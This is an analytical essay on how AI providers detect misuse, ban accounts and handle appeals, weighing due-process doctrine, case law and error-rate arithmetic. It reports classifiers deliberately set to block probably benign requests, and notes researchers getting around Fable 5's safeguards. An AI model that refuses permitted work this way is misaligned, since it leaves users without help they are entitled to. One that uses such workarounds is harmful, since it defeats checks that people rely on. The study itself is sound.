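# Due process when AI providers enforce their usage policies

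## How AI providers detect and punish suspected misuse

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), set and enforce their own usage policies, which are rules on what people may do with the models. Automated systems scan conversations for signs of fraud, weapons work, child abuse, hacking and other misuse. The provider may then warn the user, restrict or close the account, and in some cases report the user to the police. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

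AI providers' power to detect and punish misuse comes mostly from the contract that users accept when they sign up. In a report under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, OpenAI stated that all the moderation it did on its own initiative was based on its terms and conditions. The same company therefore writes the rules, gathers the evidence, decides the case and hears the appeal. Due process is the legal term for the protections that people usually have against an authority in that position, such as notice of the accusation and a chance to answer it.

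A mid-2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, shows how a case usually unfolds for the user. The developer jungwuk wrote that OpenAI had suspended their ChatGPT account under its child exploitation rule. The suspension email mentioned an earlier warning, which they could not find. They said they used ChatGPT only for programming, but had connected it to a bot that moderated a chat server. The bot's instructions included deleting sexual content involving children or teenagers, and the developer suspected that an automated filter had mistaken this instruction for a request for such content. They appealed and opened a support ticket, and a reply on the forum said the appropriate team was looking into it. OpenAI then rejected the appeal and told them it would accept no others.

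By then jungwuk had a different explanation. A translation tool on their Minecraft server also used their ChatGPT login, and a malicious player's message had probably passed through it and looked like jungwuk's own prompt. They offered time-stamped logs and asked for one review by a human.

The user is the only source for all of this, and their change of story does not make it more credible. But an innocent person would also be likely to change their explanation if they did not know which message caused the trouble and could not check because they were locked out of the account. It is also unclear from the thread whether anyone at OpenAI read the conversation.

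A classifier is an automated system that scores a conversation or account for signs of a given kind of misuse. A flag is a signal, from a classifier or a person, that an account may have broken the rules, before anyone has decided whether it did. An enforcement action is whatever the provider then does to the user, from a warning to a permanent ban. If jungwuk's story is true, the suspension was a false positive, meaning that the provider treated an innocent user as a misuser. A false negative is real misuse that the provider misses or clears. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* acknowledges that the company's safety features may produce both errors.

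### What the rules cover

Usage policies are broad. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit weapons development, malicious hacking, scams and the sexualisation of children, but also academic dishonesty, real-money gambling and political campaigning. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits dangerous or illegal activity, attacks on security, sexually explicit, hateful or violent content, and deception. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also imposes duties on business customers. For instance, a firm that uses Claude to screen job applicants must have a qualified person review the recommendation and must tell the applicants that AI played a part.

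Providers use "misuse" to mean mainly fraud, weapons, child abuse and hacking, because each could injure somebody. Whether a conversation amounts to misuse can depend on facts that do not appear in it. Anthropic forbids users to look for vulnerabilities in a computer system without the owner's authorisation, but permits this work if the owner has authorised it. A criminal hacker and a security consultant could therefore send identical prompts. Legitimate work that resembles misuse is called dual-use work. Anthropic runs verification programmes for some of it, through which security researchers and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards.

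Users can also lose an account for reasons other than suspected harm, such as their location. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company may block or suspend an account for access from a country it does not serve, and it blocks users whose payment method comes from one. If a traveller still sees the error after returning home, OpenAI suggests clearing the browser's cookies. Anthropic considers a company's ownership as well as its location. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that overseas firms controlled by owners in unsupported areas, including China, have been ineligible since 12 November. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from people who said that Anthropic had blocked them after they proved their identity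 with Russian documents.

Other grounds concern money and the provider's commercial interests. Anthropic prohibits stolen payment methods, unauthorised resale of access, training another model on Claude's outputs without permission, and using multiple accounts to avoid detection or get around a ban. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clearer limits on training rival models and a new approval requirement for intermediaries that resell model access. Breaches of commercial terms can be mundane. Google disabled one user's access to Gemini CLI, its command-line tool. In *How to file an appeal to unlock access*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user admitted to having used OpenCode, a third-party coding tool, in breach of the rules. OpenAI may also restrict an account because its holder has not completed an age check or, to protect the user, because a stranger seems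 to have taken it over.

These grounds call for different evidence. A user can often produce a document to show whether a card was stolen. Deciding whether somebody meant to commit fraud takes interpretation, and a mistaken accusation does more damage to the person accused. Yet the providers' documents do not separate harmful misuse from commercial breaches. Anthropic's Usage Policy covers ban evasion, payment fraud and resale as well as bioweapons, so a user told only of a "Usage Policy violation" cannot tell which kind of violation is alleged.

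### From flag to enforcement action

Detection begins with software, since no provider could employ enough people to read everything. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular types of violation. Several can run at once while the conversation continues as normal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching.

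A classifier typically produces a score, and the provider chooses how high the score must be to trigger a flag. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people. The threshold can differ between users. Anthropic, for example, may temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules, and remove the stricter filter after a period with few or no violations. The same sentence could therefore trigger a flag on one account but not on another.

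In hash matching, the provider computes a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image and compares it with those of known child sexual abuse material. A match is strong evidence, but the method can find only images that someone has already identified. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company detects new material with a classifier built by Thorn, a child-protection organisation. The classifier has to estimate what an unfamiliar image shows, so it is more prone to error than hash matching.

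Some misuse is visible only across many messages. An automated influence campaign, for example, may consist of hundreds of harmless-looking requests. To detect this kind of misuse, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across the account. Its investigators also look for unusual spikes in activity and monitor social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums for people discussing how to abuse the service. A user may therefore come under suspicion because of a pattern of activity and have no single prompt to explain or deny.

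Providers rely less on reports from other people, who rarely see the conversations. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* invites reports on chats that a user has shared and on GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and can publish.

It is not entirely clear how often a person reviews a flag before the provider acts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement mainly about violence, says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, and may find a violation, pass the case on for closer review, or dismiss it as low risk. A week later, OpenAI's general page about enforcement said only that its team "may review flagged content". This more cautious wording leaves room for enforcement that no person has checked. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers developers who use Gemini through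 its programming interface (API), similarly says that authorised employees "may assess" flagged material and confirm or correct the automated result. Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days for this purpose.

Review can also depend on the customer's contract. On its cloud platform, Google may log suspicious prompts and have employees read them if the customer signed up under the standard online terms. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from human review by default. For the most capable Claude and GPT models that it hosts, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's developer run automated checks on them.

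Enforcement ranges from changing a single answer to closing an account. Anthropic can add instructions mid-conversation to steer the model's answer, or stop the model from answering. It does not regard a blocked answer, by itself, as a sign that the user broke a rule. Once it suspects a violation, it reserves the right to warn users or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI says it typically responds with a warning or a block, and bans users for egregious behaviour in "a very limited set of circumstances". It can also stop a user from sharing a chat or remove a GPT from its store. Google may first email API customers to understand what they are doing, then limit or pause their access, and close the account as a last resort.

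Providers largely skip lighter penalties when they suspect the most serious offences. When OpenAI finds an offence that warrants a ban, it aims to cut off access immediately and may ban the same person's other accounts. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 statement on child safety that it reports all child sexual abuse material, including requests for it, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, and immediately bans the associated accounts.

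Finally, providers notify the user and offer a way to appeal. OpenAI puts an appeal link in its emails and offers a separate form for people who cannot open the emails. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* page requires users to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page directs consumers to a link in the restriction notice.

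### How AI services differ from social media

Many of these detection and enforcement methods come from social media, where platforms have moderated posts at scale for years. The comparison is useful, but AI services differ from social media in ways that affect what a fair procedure can look like.

Normally, only the user and the provider can see a chat with an AI model. This makes automated scanning more intrusive than it is on a social network. It also makes errors harder for outsiders to discover, because there is no audience to complain about a chat, defend it, or point out that the provider left a similar one alone. Privacy also affects how the DSA applies, since its duties apply to certain kinds of intermediary service. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as falling within the law.

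The harm that AI providers fear is often something a user might do, rather than the text itself. Removing a defamatory post from a platform solves most of the problem, because the post itself does the harm. An AI provider that sees a question about explosives, by contrast, has to guess what the person will do next. OpenAI acknowledges that a user may never mention the target, means or timing of planned violence, and has kept its criteria for contacting the police flexible for that reason. A prediction about a person is harder to prove than a breach visible in the text, and harder for the user to refute. The contrast is not absolute, since abuse imagery is unlawful in itself on either kind of service, and a threat on a social network may also signal a planned act.

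Attackers may also study how a provider enforces its policies. Spammers do this to social networks too, but some people who probe an AI provider's safeguards want help with a serious crime, and a precise explanation of a ban can teach them how to avoid the next one. OpenAI has found banned users opening new accounts to carry on. Providers therefore have a real reason to keep their methods secret, though it is also a convenient one because secrecy hides their mistakes equally well.

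Lastly, firms rely on these services for their daily work. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that a mistaken closure was blocking their production workflow. Enforcement can also affect people other than the one who typed the prompt. Anthropic may put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, including members whose own accounts are in good standing. It also bases warnings to API customers on the amount of violating behaviour across their account, so a developer whose product serves thousands of strangers is in effect answerable for all of them. In child safety cases, OpenAI tries to soften this by notifying developers when their users try to produce abuse material and giving them a chance to ban the offender. That only works if the provider can tell the developer from the developer's users. If jungwuk's second explanation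 is correct, OpenAI could not, because a stranger's message had arrived under the developer's own login.

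## What due process means when the enforcer is a private company

Procedural due process concerns how an authority reaches a decision against somebody. Its core is what the law professor Stephen Yeazell called "the right to know why and to respond" in *Fair Hearing* (1986). Someone reasonably impartial should also make the decision.

People who complain about a ban sometimes object to the rule itself. Kimmins (2026), in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, reported on an Anthropic policy aimed at people who repeatedly abuse Claude. A user may find it absurd to punish rudeness to software. Better procedure would not resolve that objection, because the user may have done what Anthropic alleges.

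Due process is also distinct from accuracy. A provider could reduce wrongful bans by training a better classifier without hearing from any users, and a careful hearing can still reach the wrong result. Even a correct ban can be unfair if the user can't tell it from a mistake. Procedure improves accuracy mainly because accused people know things that the provider does not. The developer jungwuk, for instance, knew that a moderation bot and a translation tool were using the same ChatGPT login.

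Due process is also different from good customer service. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes how technology companies adopted a "customer service" model of governance, built on their existing procedures for managing customers' concerns. Because service is discretionary, a company can restore a valuable client's account as a favour and send everyone else a polite template. Due process requires it to answer unprofitable and unpleasant users as well. An instant reply may be good service, but it is a poor hearing if it doesn't respond to what the user said. Meta's AI has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the only way to appeal was often more AI.

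### How much procedure is enough

In *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975), the US appeals judge Henry Friendly set out the protections that a person might want when a government agency decides their case. Ballotpedia lists ten of them:

- an unbiased tribunal
- notice of the proposed action and the grounds for it
- a chance to argue against the action
- a right to present evidence and call witnesses
- a right to know the opposing evidence
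- a right to cross-examine hostile witnesses
- a decision based only on the evidence presented
- a chance to have a lawyer
- a record of the evidence
- written findings and reasons

Some of the most expensive due process protections matter little for an AI ban. There is usually no hostile witness to cross-examine, because the main evidence is the user's own conversation. Giving the user access to that evidence costs less and would often be the most useful protection, since users can't explain a message without knowing which one it was. When a ban is based on a pattern of activity, the user may accept that every message is genuine but dispute the conclusion drawn from them.

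US courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had decided, on written evidence, that a worker named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his benefits stopped. He argued that he should have had an evidentiary hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much additional safeguards would probably reduce it
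3. the government's interest, including the money and work that those safeguards would take

Eldridge lost on all three factors. The Court thought that a disabled worker probably needed the payments less than a welfare recipient, who did have a right to a prior hearing. It considered specialists' medical reports reliable, so it expected a hearing to add little. It also thought that hearings on demand would cost too much for the good they did. But Eldridge had far more protection than most banned AI users. The agency had given him its tentative view, he could see the evidence and reply in writing, and he had a right to a full hearing later, with back payments if he won.

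The test can be put as rough arithmetic. An extra safeguard is worth having when

*reduction in the chance of error × harm done by an error > cost of the safeguard, including the cost of delay.*

Suppose a freelance developer tests clients' websites for security holes with their permission, and a provider mistakes this for hacking and bans them. The developer loses a tool in the middle of a contract and, unlike Eldridge, gets no back payment. As with other dual-use work, the risk of error is high, but asking the developer for the client's authorisation would often settle the question. If, for illustration, a review cost $20 and prevented one wrongful ban in every 50 cases, it would be worth doing whenever a wrongful ban caused more than $1,000 of damage, which a freelancer could lose in a few days. The provider could block security-related requests while it waited for a reply, so the delay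 would carry little risk. The developer should therefore get notice and a chance to respond before any permanent ban.

Now suppose that a user seems to be asking how to make a pathogen more transmissible. The user may be a vaccine researcher, so the risk of error may be just as high, but waiting is far more dangerous. If there is one chance in a million that three more days of access would contribute to an attack costing $10 billion, the expected loss is $10,000. Three days of access are worth less than that to almost any user, so the provider should suspend the account before holding a hearing. After that, a hearing no longer gives a dangerous user extra time. The danger therefore justifies delaying the hearing, reviewing the case with great care and perhaps disclosing less of the evidence, but it does not justify refusing a hearing altogether.

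One weakness of this arithmetic is that it sets no minimum. If the estimated cost is high enough, it can justify providing no procedure at all, and a provider would make most of the estimates itself. *The Goss Principle* (Davis, 1979) suggests a minimum for cases in which the facts are in doubt but a trial would clearly be inappropriate. The authority need only explain the charges and the evidence and let the person respond. An exchange of emails could meet that standard.

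### Why the US Constitution does not bind AI providers

The constitutional guarantee of due process restrains governments. Under the state action doctrine, a private body has constitutional duties only if it counts as a "state actor". A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), explains the three ways this can happen. The state may compel the private body to take the action, be entwined with its work, or delegate a public function to it.

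The case shows how hard the last of these is to prove. New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run public access television channels, which had to air the public's programmes on a first-come, first-served basis. The nonprofit suspended two producers, who said it was punishing them for a film that criticised it. They sued under the First Amendment and lost. The Supreme Court held that a private body becomes a state actor in this way only if it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, such as running elections, and that providing a place for speech does not qualify. *Private Publishers Aren't State Actors* (Goldman, 2019) quotes the majority's examples of private businesses that provide such a place, which were grocery stores with community bulletin boards and comedy clubs with open mic nights.

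AI providers are further from the state than the city-appointed nonprofit in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) was. No city appointed OpenAI to run ChatGPT. New AI laws would not by themselves make AI providers state actors, because extensive regulation does not automatically turn a company's decisions into the state's, according to Justia's summary of the ruling.

Cases are harder when officials pressure a company informally. The *Harvard Law Review* comment warns of "collateral censorship", in which a government encourages private intermediaries to silence their users, and argues that a broad reading of the ruling would leave those users without constitutional protection. An open order is easier to classify. Masnick (2026) reported on Techdirt that Anthropic shut down access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 after the Trump administration imposed export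 controls on them. The government made that decision, so complaints about its fairness belonged with the government.

Users have also sued platforms under ordinary law, usually without success. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), which Justia summarises, a California appeal court rejected a suit over a permanent suspension. It relied on Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields online services from liability for editorial decisions about other people's content. The court also found no breach of contract, because Twitter's terms let it close accounts "for any or no reason", as Goldman notes in *Planning to Sue Twitter Over an Account Suspension?*. In *Sepaniak King v. Facebook, Inc* (2021), a user complained that Facebook had refused to say how she had broken its rules. A federal court dismissed her claims but let her rewrite the claim that Facebook had breached its implied duty of good faith.

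Section 230 may protect AI providers less well than it protects social media companies. In *Meta Defeats Two More Account Termination/Content Removal Lawsuits*, Goldman quotes a court that applied it because Meta was deciding whether to exclude material that people "seek to post online". Somebody who chats privately with Claude is not posting anything. But the contract would still be an obstacle for a user who sues, and some providers' terms also send disputes to private arbitration instead of court.

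### The California right to fair procedure

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has an older doctrine that binds some private bodies. The state's Supreme Court traced the doctrine's history in *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co* (2000). In 1888 the court ruled against a tailors' union that had expelled a member for an offence punishable only by a fine. It later extended the principle to organisations with power over people's careers. In the two *Pinsker* cases (1969 and 1974), associations of orthodontists had rejected a dentist because he shared patients with a less qualified partner, and had not let him answer the charge. The court held that membership was a "practical necessity" for a successful career in the field, even if a dentist could work without it. The associations' decisions therefore had to be rational and procedurally fair.

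The insurer MetLife removed Louis Potvin, an obstetrician, from its lists of preferred doctors. Their contract allowed either side to end it without cause on 30 days' notice. When Potvin pressed for an explanation, MetLife said his malpractice history did not meet its standard. It refused doctors who had faced more than two lawsuits, and he had faced four. Potvin said that other insurers then dropped him too and that he kept only a small fraction of his patients.

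The California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that an insurer must follow fair procedure if it is so powerful that removing an ordinary, competent doctor would significantly impair the doctor's ability to practise in the area. It sent the case back for evidence on whether MetLife had such power. If it did, MetLife could not use the "without cause" clause as a defence.

In *Boermeester v. Carry* (2023), the court applied the fair procedure doctrine to a private university that had expelled a student for violence against a former partner. The court said that constitutional due process did not apply, because there was no state action, and accepted that the university had no "virtual monopoly". It still required fair procedure, because education is an important quasi-public service and an expelled student may struggle to finish a degree elsewhere. The university had to give notice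 of the charges and a meaningful chance to respond, but not a live hearing with cross-examination. The court added that a written response may sometimes be enough.

A banned developer could use parts of this case law. AI providers' terms, like MetLife's, give them wide power to end the relationship, but under *Potvin* such a clause cannot defeat the right to fair procedure where that right exists. Courts also protect people who already have a benefit more strongly than those applying for one. But the developer would have to show that a ban seriously impairs an ordinary developer's ability to work, and a personal loss of income would not prove that. Potvin's removal allegedly led other insurers to drop him, whereas a developer banned by Anthropic can normally open an OpenAI account the same day. Most banned users would therefore probably fail today. Their case would be much stronger if providers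 began sharing lists of banned users, because a single mistaken accusation could then shut a developer out of every major service.

### The case for due process without a legal duty

For most US users, then, the argument for due process has to be moral and practical. (European and data protection law give some users more.) It depends on four premises:

1. A ban can do serious harm.
2. The user cannot easily go elsewhere.
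3. The provider judges its own case.
4. Fair procedure reduces error at a bearable cost.

The harm from losing an account varies widely. Somebody who uses a free chatbot for recipes loses little. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* collected unverified reports in November 2026 of lost shared team accounts and subscriptions costing $200 a month. Some users said they could no longer reach their saved chats and memories.

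Defenders of freedom of contract can accept all this and still deny that the provider owes anyone a hearing. Justice Janice Rogers Brown, dissenting in *Potvin*, wrote that textile workers and bank employees may lose their homes after a layoff, yet nobody thinks they have a right to a hearing first. She is right that harm alone does not create that right. But a layoff does not normally accuse the worker of anything. A provider that bans someone for child exploitation or fraud is making a factual claim about that person, and the claim may be false. Freedom of contract is therefore a better defence of closing an account for business reasons than of closing one for misconduct. This difference also gives providers an incentive to offer no reason, which is why the court's refusal to enforce the "without cause" clause matters.

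Rival services considerably weaken the second premise. A banned user can switch to another provider, or download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where no provider can switch it off. Switching is harder for a firm that has built and tested its product around one model, or for a freelancer whose client insists on a particular one. Providers should be careful with this objection, because if an innocent developer can replace the service in an afternoon, many criminals can too, and the ban then protects the public less than the provider supposes.

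Providers judge their own cases. They also have a reason to err towards banning, since a wrongful ban may lose them one subscription while a missed attacker could bring lawsuits and terrible publicity. With a large corporate customer, they may instead have a reason to avoid a ban. Providers can answer that somebody has to act within minutes when a person is using an account to commit fraud, and that only they have the logs and the expertise. This is a good reason to let them make the first decision, but a weaker reason to let the same team make the final one after the account is closed and the emergency is over.

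Cost is the most serious objection to having people review bans. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes would have taken 2.85 million hours, or about 2,850 people working full time for those six months. When there are many cases, review can also become a formality. According to Blackwell, a typical commercial content moderator reviews hundreds of items a day and has seconds for each decision.

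But a provider does not have to review every ban with equal care. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts is unlikely to contest each closure honestly. If one banned user in a hundred asked for a review, about 29 people could handle the reviews. The harder problem is that fraudsters could use AI to write thousands of plausible appeals. Providers might then have to prioritize older or paying accounts, which would be unfair to new and free users.

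The benefit of a hearing also depends on the accusation. It is large when the user has information the provider lacks, such as a client's permission for a security test. It is small when an uploaded image matches a known picture of child abuse, unless someone else was using the account. Some guilty users will lie convincingly, so a hearing can clear people who broke the rules as well as people who were wrongly accused.

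### The comparison with bank accounts

Critics have compared AI bans with "debanking", in which a bank closes the account of a customer it suspects of crime or finds embarrassing. In both cases a private company acts on suspicion, may say little about its reasons, and leaves the customer trying to prove their innocence.

Capital One closed roughly 385 accounts connected to the Trump Organization in 2021, and five years later the two sides were still arguing in court about why (Cushing 2026, Techdirt). The bank cites money laundering concerns. The Trump Organization alleges that the bank wanted to distance itself from Donald Trump after the Capitol riot and invented the money laundering explanation later. An allegation like this is much easier to test if the company wrote down a specific reason and sent it to the customer at the time, and the same is true when an AI provider bans a user.

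The comparison with banks is less convincing as an argument for a right to keep the account, because most people need a bank account to receive wages and pay rent, and few depend on a chatbot that much. But a bank that closes an account still owes the customer the balance, whereas a banned AI user may lose years of saved work. US banks must also report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and the law forbids them to tell the customer about the report. AI providers mostly choose how much to disclose, so they cannot use the same excuse for silence.

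### Whether fair treatment makes people follow the rules

Providers may have a selfish reason to be fair, since users who think enforcement is fair may be more likely to follow the rules. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents for his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He found that those who thought the police and courts used fair procedures were more likely to see the law as legitimate, and that those who saw it as legitimate were more likely to obey it. Fear of punishment mattered less. Tyler relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, mostly everyday offences such as speeding, so his results may not carry over fully to misuse of AI.

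The benefits of warnings and explanations are most plausible for users who break a rule by accident. Earlier research that Blackwell reviews found that many social media users first learn of a platform's rules after breaking one. A person who did not know that a provider prohibits a certain third-party coding tool will probably stop using it after a clear warning. If the provider bans them without explanation, they may open another account and repeat the mistake.

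Members of a fraud ring, by contrast, know that fraud is forbidden and are unlikely to stop because a provider treated them courteously. Tyler's research therefore supports warnings and explanations for ordinary users who commit minor breaches, but offers little help against determined attackers.

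## How often enforcement decisions are wrong

The value of a hearing depends partly on how often the provider would be wrong without one. Providers publish related figures, such as the share of harmless requests that their classifiers block or the share of appeals that succeed, but neither of these is the error rate of their bans.

Some confusion about error rates comes from measuring them over different groups of users. The false positive rate is the share of innocent users whom the provider flags. The wrongful share is the share of flagged or banned users who are innocent. A provider can have a tiny false positive rate and a large wrongful share, because innocent users vastly outnumber misusers.

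### Why an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts and 0.1% of the account holders misuse the service (the base rate). The provider's detector catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent users. A person then reviews every flag and clears 90% of the flagged innocent users and, by mistake, 10% of the flagged misusers.

| | Misusers | Innocent users | Innocent share |
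|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100,000 | 99,900,000 | 99.9% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90,000 | 99,900 | 53% |
| Still flagged after review | 81,000 | 9,990 | 11% |

The detector treats 99.9% of innocent people correctly, yet more than half of the people it flags are innocent. If the provider banned everybody with a flag, most of its bans would be wrong. The general formula is

*wrongful share = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + db]*

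where *b* is the base rate, *f* is the false positive rate and *d* is the share of misusers that the detector catches.

The wrongful share depends heavily on how common misuse is. With the same detector and no review, it would be 10% if one user in 100 were a misuser, and 92% if only one in 10,000 were. A provider therefore can't calculate this share just by testing its classifier. It also needs to know how common misuse is, which is hard to measure when misusers hide.

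The base rate also differs between offences. Payment fraud is probably far more common than attempts to build a biological weapon. If the classifiers for both were equally good, a much larger share of the people flagged for weapons work would be innocent. The most serious accusations may therefore be the least reliable, unless the evidence is unusually strong, as it is with hash matching.

Review helps a great deal in this example, but reviewers have to look at 189,900 cases, and they mistakenly clear 9,000 misusers. The detector had already missed another 10,000, so 19,000 of the original 100,000 misusers keep their accounts.

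Reviewers may also clear fewer than the assumed 90% of innocent users, because a reviewer who reads the same ambiguous messages as the classifier may make the same mistake. If reviewers cleared only half of the innocent users, 49,950 would remain and the wrongful share would be 38%.

### False positive rates for misuse classifiers

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a false positive figure from real traffic. The system it describes looks for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that uses little compute first screens every exchange using the model's internal activations, the intermediate calculations behind its answer. It passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which can block the answer. Because the first stage doesn't block anything by itself, Anthropic can let it raise more false alarms.

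In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The previous version had increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

But 0.05% is a rate per request, and a regular user sends many requests. If each harmless request had an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, somebody who sent 1,000 of them would have a 39% chance of at least one false block:

*1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39*

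A provider can reduce this problem by waiting for several flags before acting against an account. On the same assumptions, the chance of three or more false flags in 1,000 requests is 1.4%.

False flags are not independent, because a classifier that wrongly flags one of a virologist's questions will probably flag the next one for the same reason. If it wrongly flags 1% of the virologist's requests, three or more false flags in 1,000 requests are almost certain. Counting flags therefore protects ordinary users well but does little for people whose legitimate work resembles misuse.

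An experiment at the AI developer Reflection AI shows how much the rate depends on who is using the service. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a hacking detector on several kinds of harmless material without changing its threshold. It flagged:

- 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions
- 5.44% of the harmless conversations in the main test set, which covered a range of cyber-related tasks
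- 5.73% of 750 harmless cybersecurity requests from a test for needless refusals

The rate was about ten times higher for the security material than for ordinary coding. A provider that published only an average across all its users would hide this difference, because most users never ask about security.

Alfano and colleagues measured false alerts per session, which is closer to what a user experiences than a rate per request. They point out that longer sessions create more chances for a false alert, and some of theirs ran to about a million tokens (the small units of text a model processes). An account can have many sessions, which raises its chance of being falsely flagged at least once. At a rate of 0.56% per session, a developer with 200 sessions would have roughly a two in three chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent.

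The results also depend on who decides what counts as harmless. In the main test set, a language model labelled each passage as harmful or harmless, and the researchers excluded any passage it could not firmly label. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but it removes some of the borderline cases in which a real user is most likely to be wrongly accused.

#### False positives that the provider chose

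Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign, which it calls a "safety margin". Fable 5 was much more capable at hacking and biology than Anthropic's earlier public models, so the company made the margin much larger than before. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked their technique but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

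Anthropic initially blocked almost everything related to biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company expected many false positives and accepted them so that it could release the model for other uses. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in testing. In September, it wrote that the safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Opus 5.

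At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes sessions in which someone was attempting misuse, so it is not a false positive rate.

A wide safety margin is easier to defend when the consequence is small. A request blocked on Fable 5 normally goes to a less capable model, so an innocent user gets a weaker answer and no accusation. A provider that banned people at the same threshold would be punishing people it believed were probably innocent. It can use the same classifier to block requests and to ban users, but it needs much stronger evidence for a ban.

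The user may not have written the text that triggered the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier chats. If a student asks for a summary of a web page, something on the page could trigger a block. The developer jungwuk suspected a similar mistake.

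Anthropic says on the same help page that it charges for some blocked requests involving biology, attempts to copy the model, or the development of advanced AI, and that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories. Anthropic must have estimated the rate for each category to make that comparison, but the page does not give the estimates.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Appeals concern the bans themselves, rather than the flags examined in classifier tests. Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of bans, appeals and successful appeals ("overturns"). The table starts with the second half of 2024, when Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, few of which it later restored. The three columns on the right are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

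| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per ban | Overturn rate | Overturns per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1M | 36k | 1.5k | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690k | 35k | 1.0k | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45M | 52k | 1.7k | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4M | 398k | 42k | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and overturns about twenty-fivefold. At the previous overturn rate, Anthropic would have reversed around 13,000 bans in the first half of 2026, so the rise in bans doesn't explain the other 29,000 or so reversals. Anthropic may have made mistakes more often, or its reviewers may have become more careful or more lenient. It could also have banned tens of thousands of innocent users because of a single faulty rule, then reinstated them together. The totals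 don't show which of these happened.

Treating 0.37% as Anthropic's error rate assumes that everyone who did not appeal was guilty. About 96.5% of the bans had no appeal. Some innocent users will not have appealed because they missed the email, barely used the account, or expected Anthropic to reject whatever they wrote.

The 10.6% overturn rate has a different problem, which is that it covers only people who chose to appeal. An innocent person who relies on Claude for work has a strong reason to appeal, while someone who runs a thousand fake accounts may just open more. If this is the usual pattern, innocent people are overrepresented among those who appeal, and the share of all bans that are wrong is below 10.6%. But guilty users with valuable accounts also have a reason to appeal.

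Anthropic also reviews appeals against its own decisions. A reviewer who has the same records as the first decision-maker, and reads the rule in the same way, may confirm a mistake. A reviewer may also wrongly restore the account of someone who lies convincingly. A reversal does not always mean that the original decision was wrong, because a provider might restore the account of someone who admits a minor breach and promises to stop, like the Gemini user who had connected a prohibited coding tool.

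The following table shows how much the estimated error rate depends on the people who never appealed. It uses the figures for the first half of 2026 and generously assumes that Anthropic decided every appeal correctly.

| Assumed innocent share of those who never appealed | Innocent users banned | Wrongful share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 152,000 | 1.3% |
| 5% | 592,000 | 5.2% |
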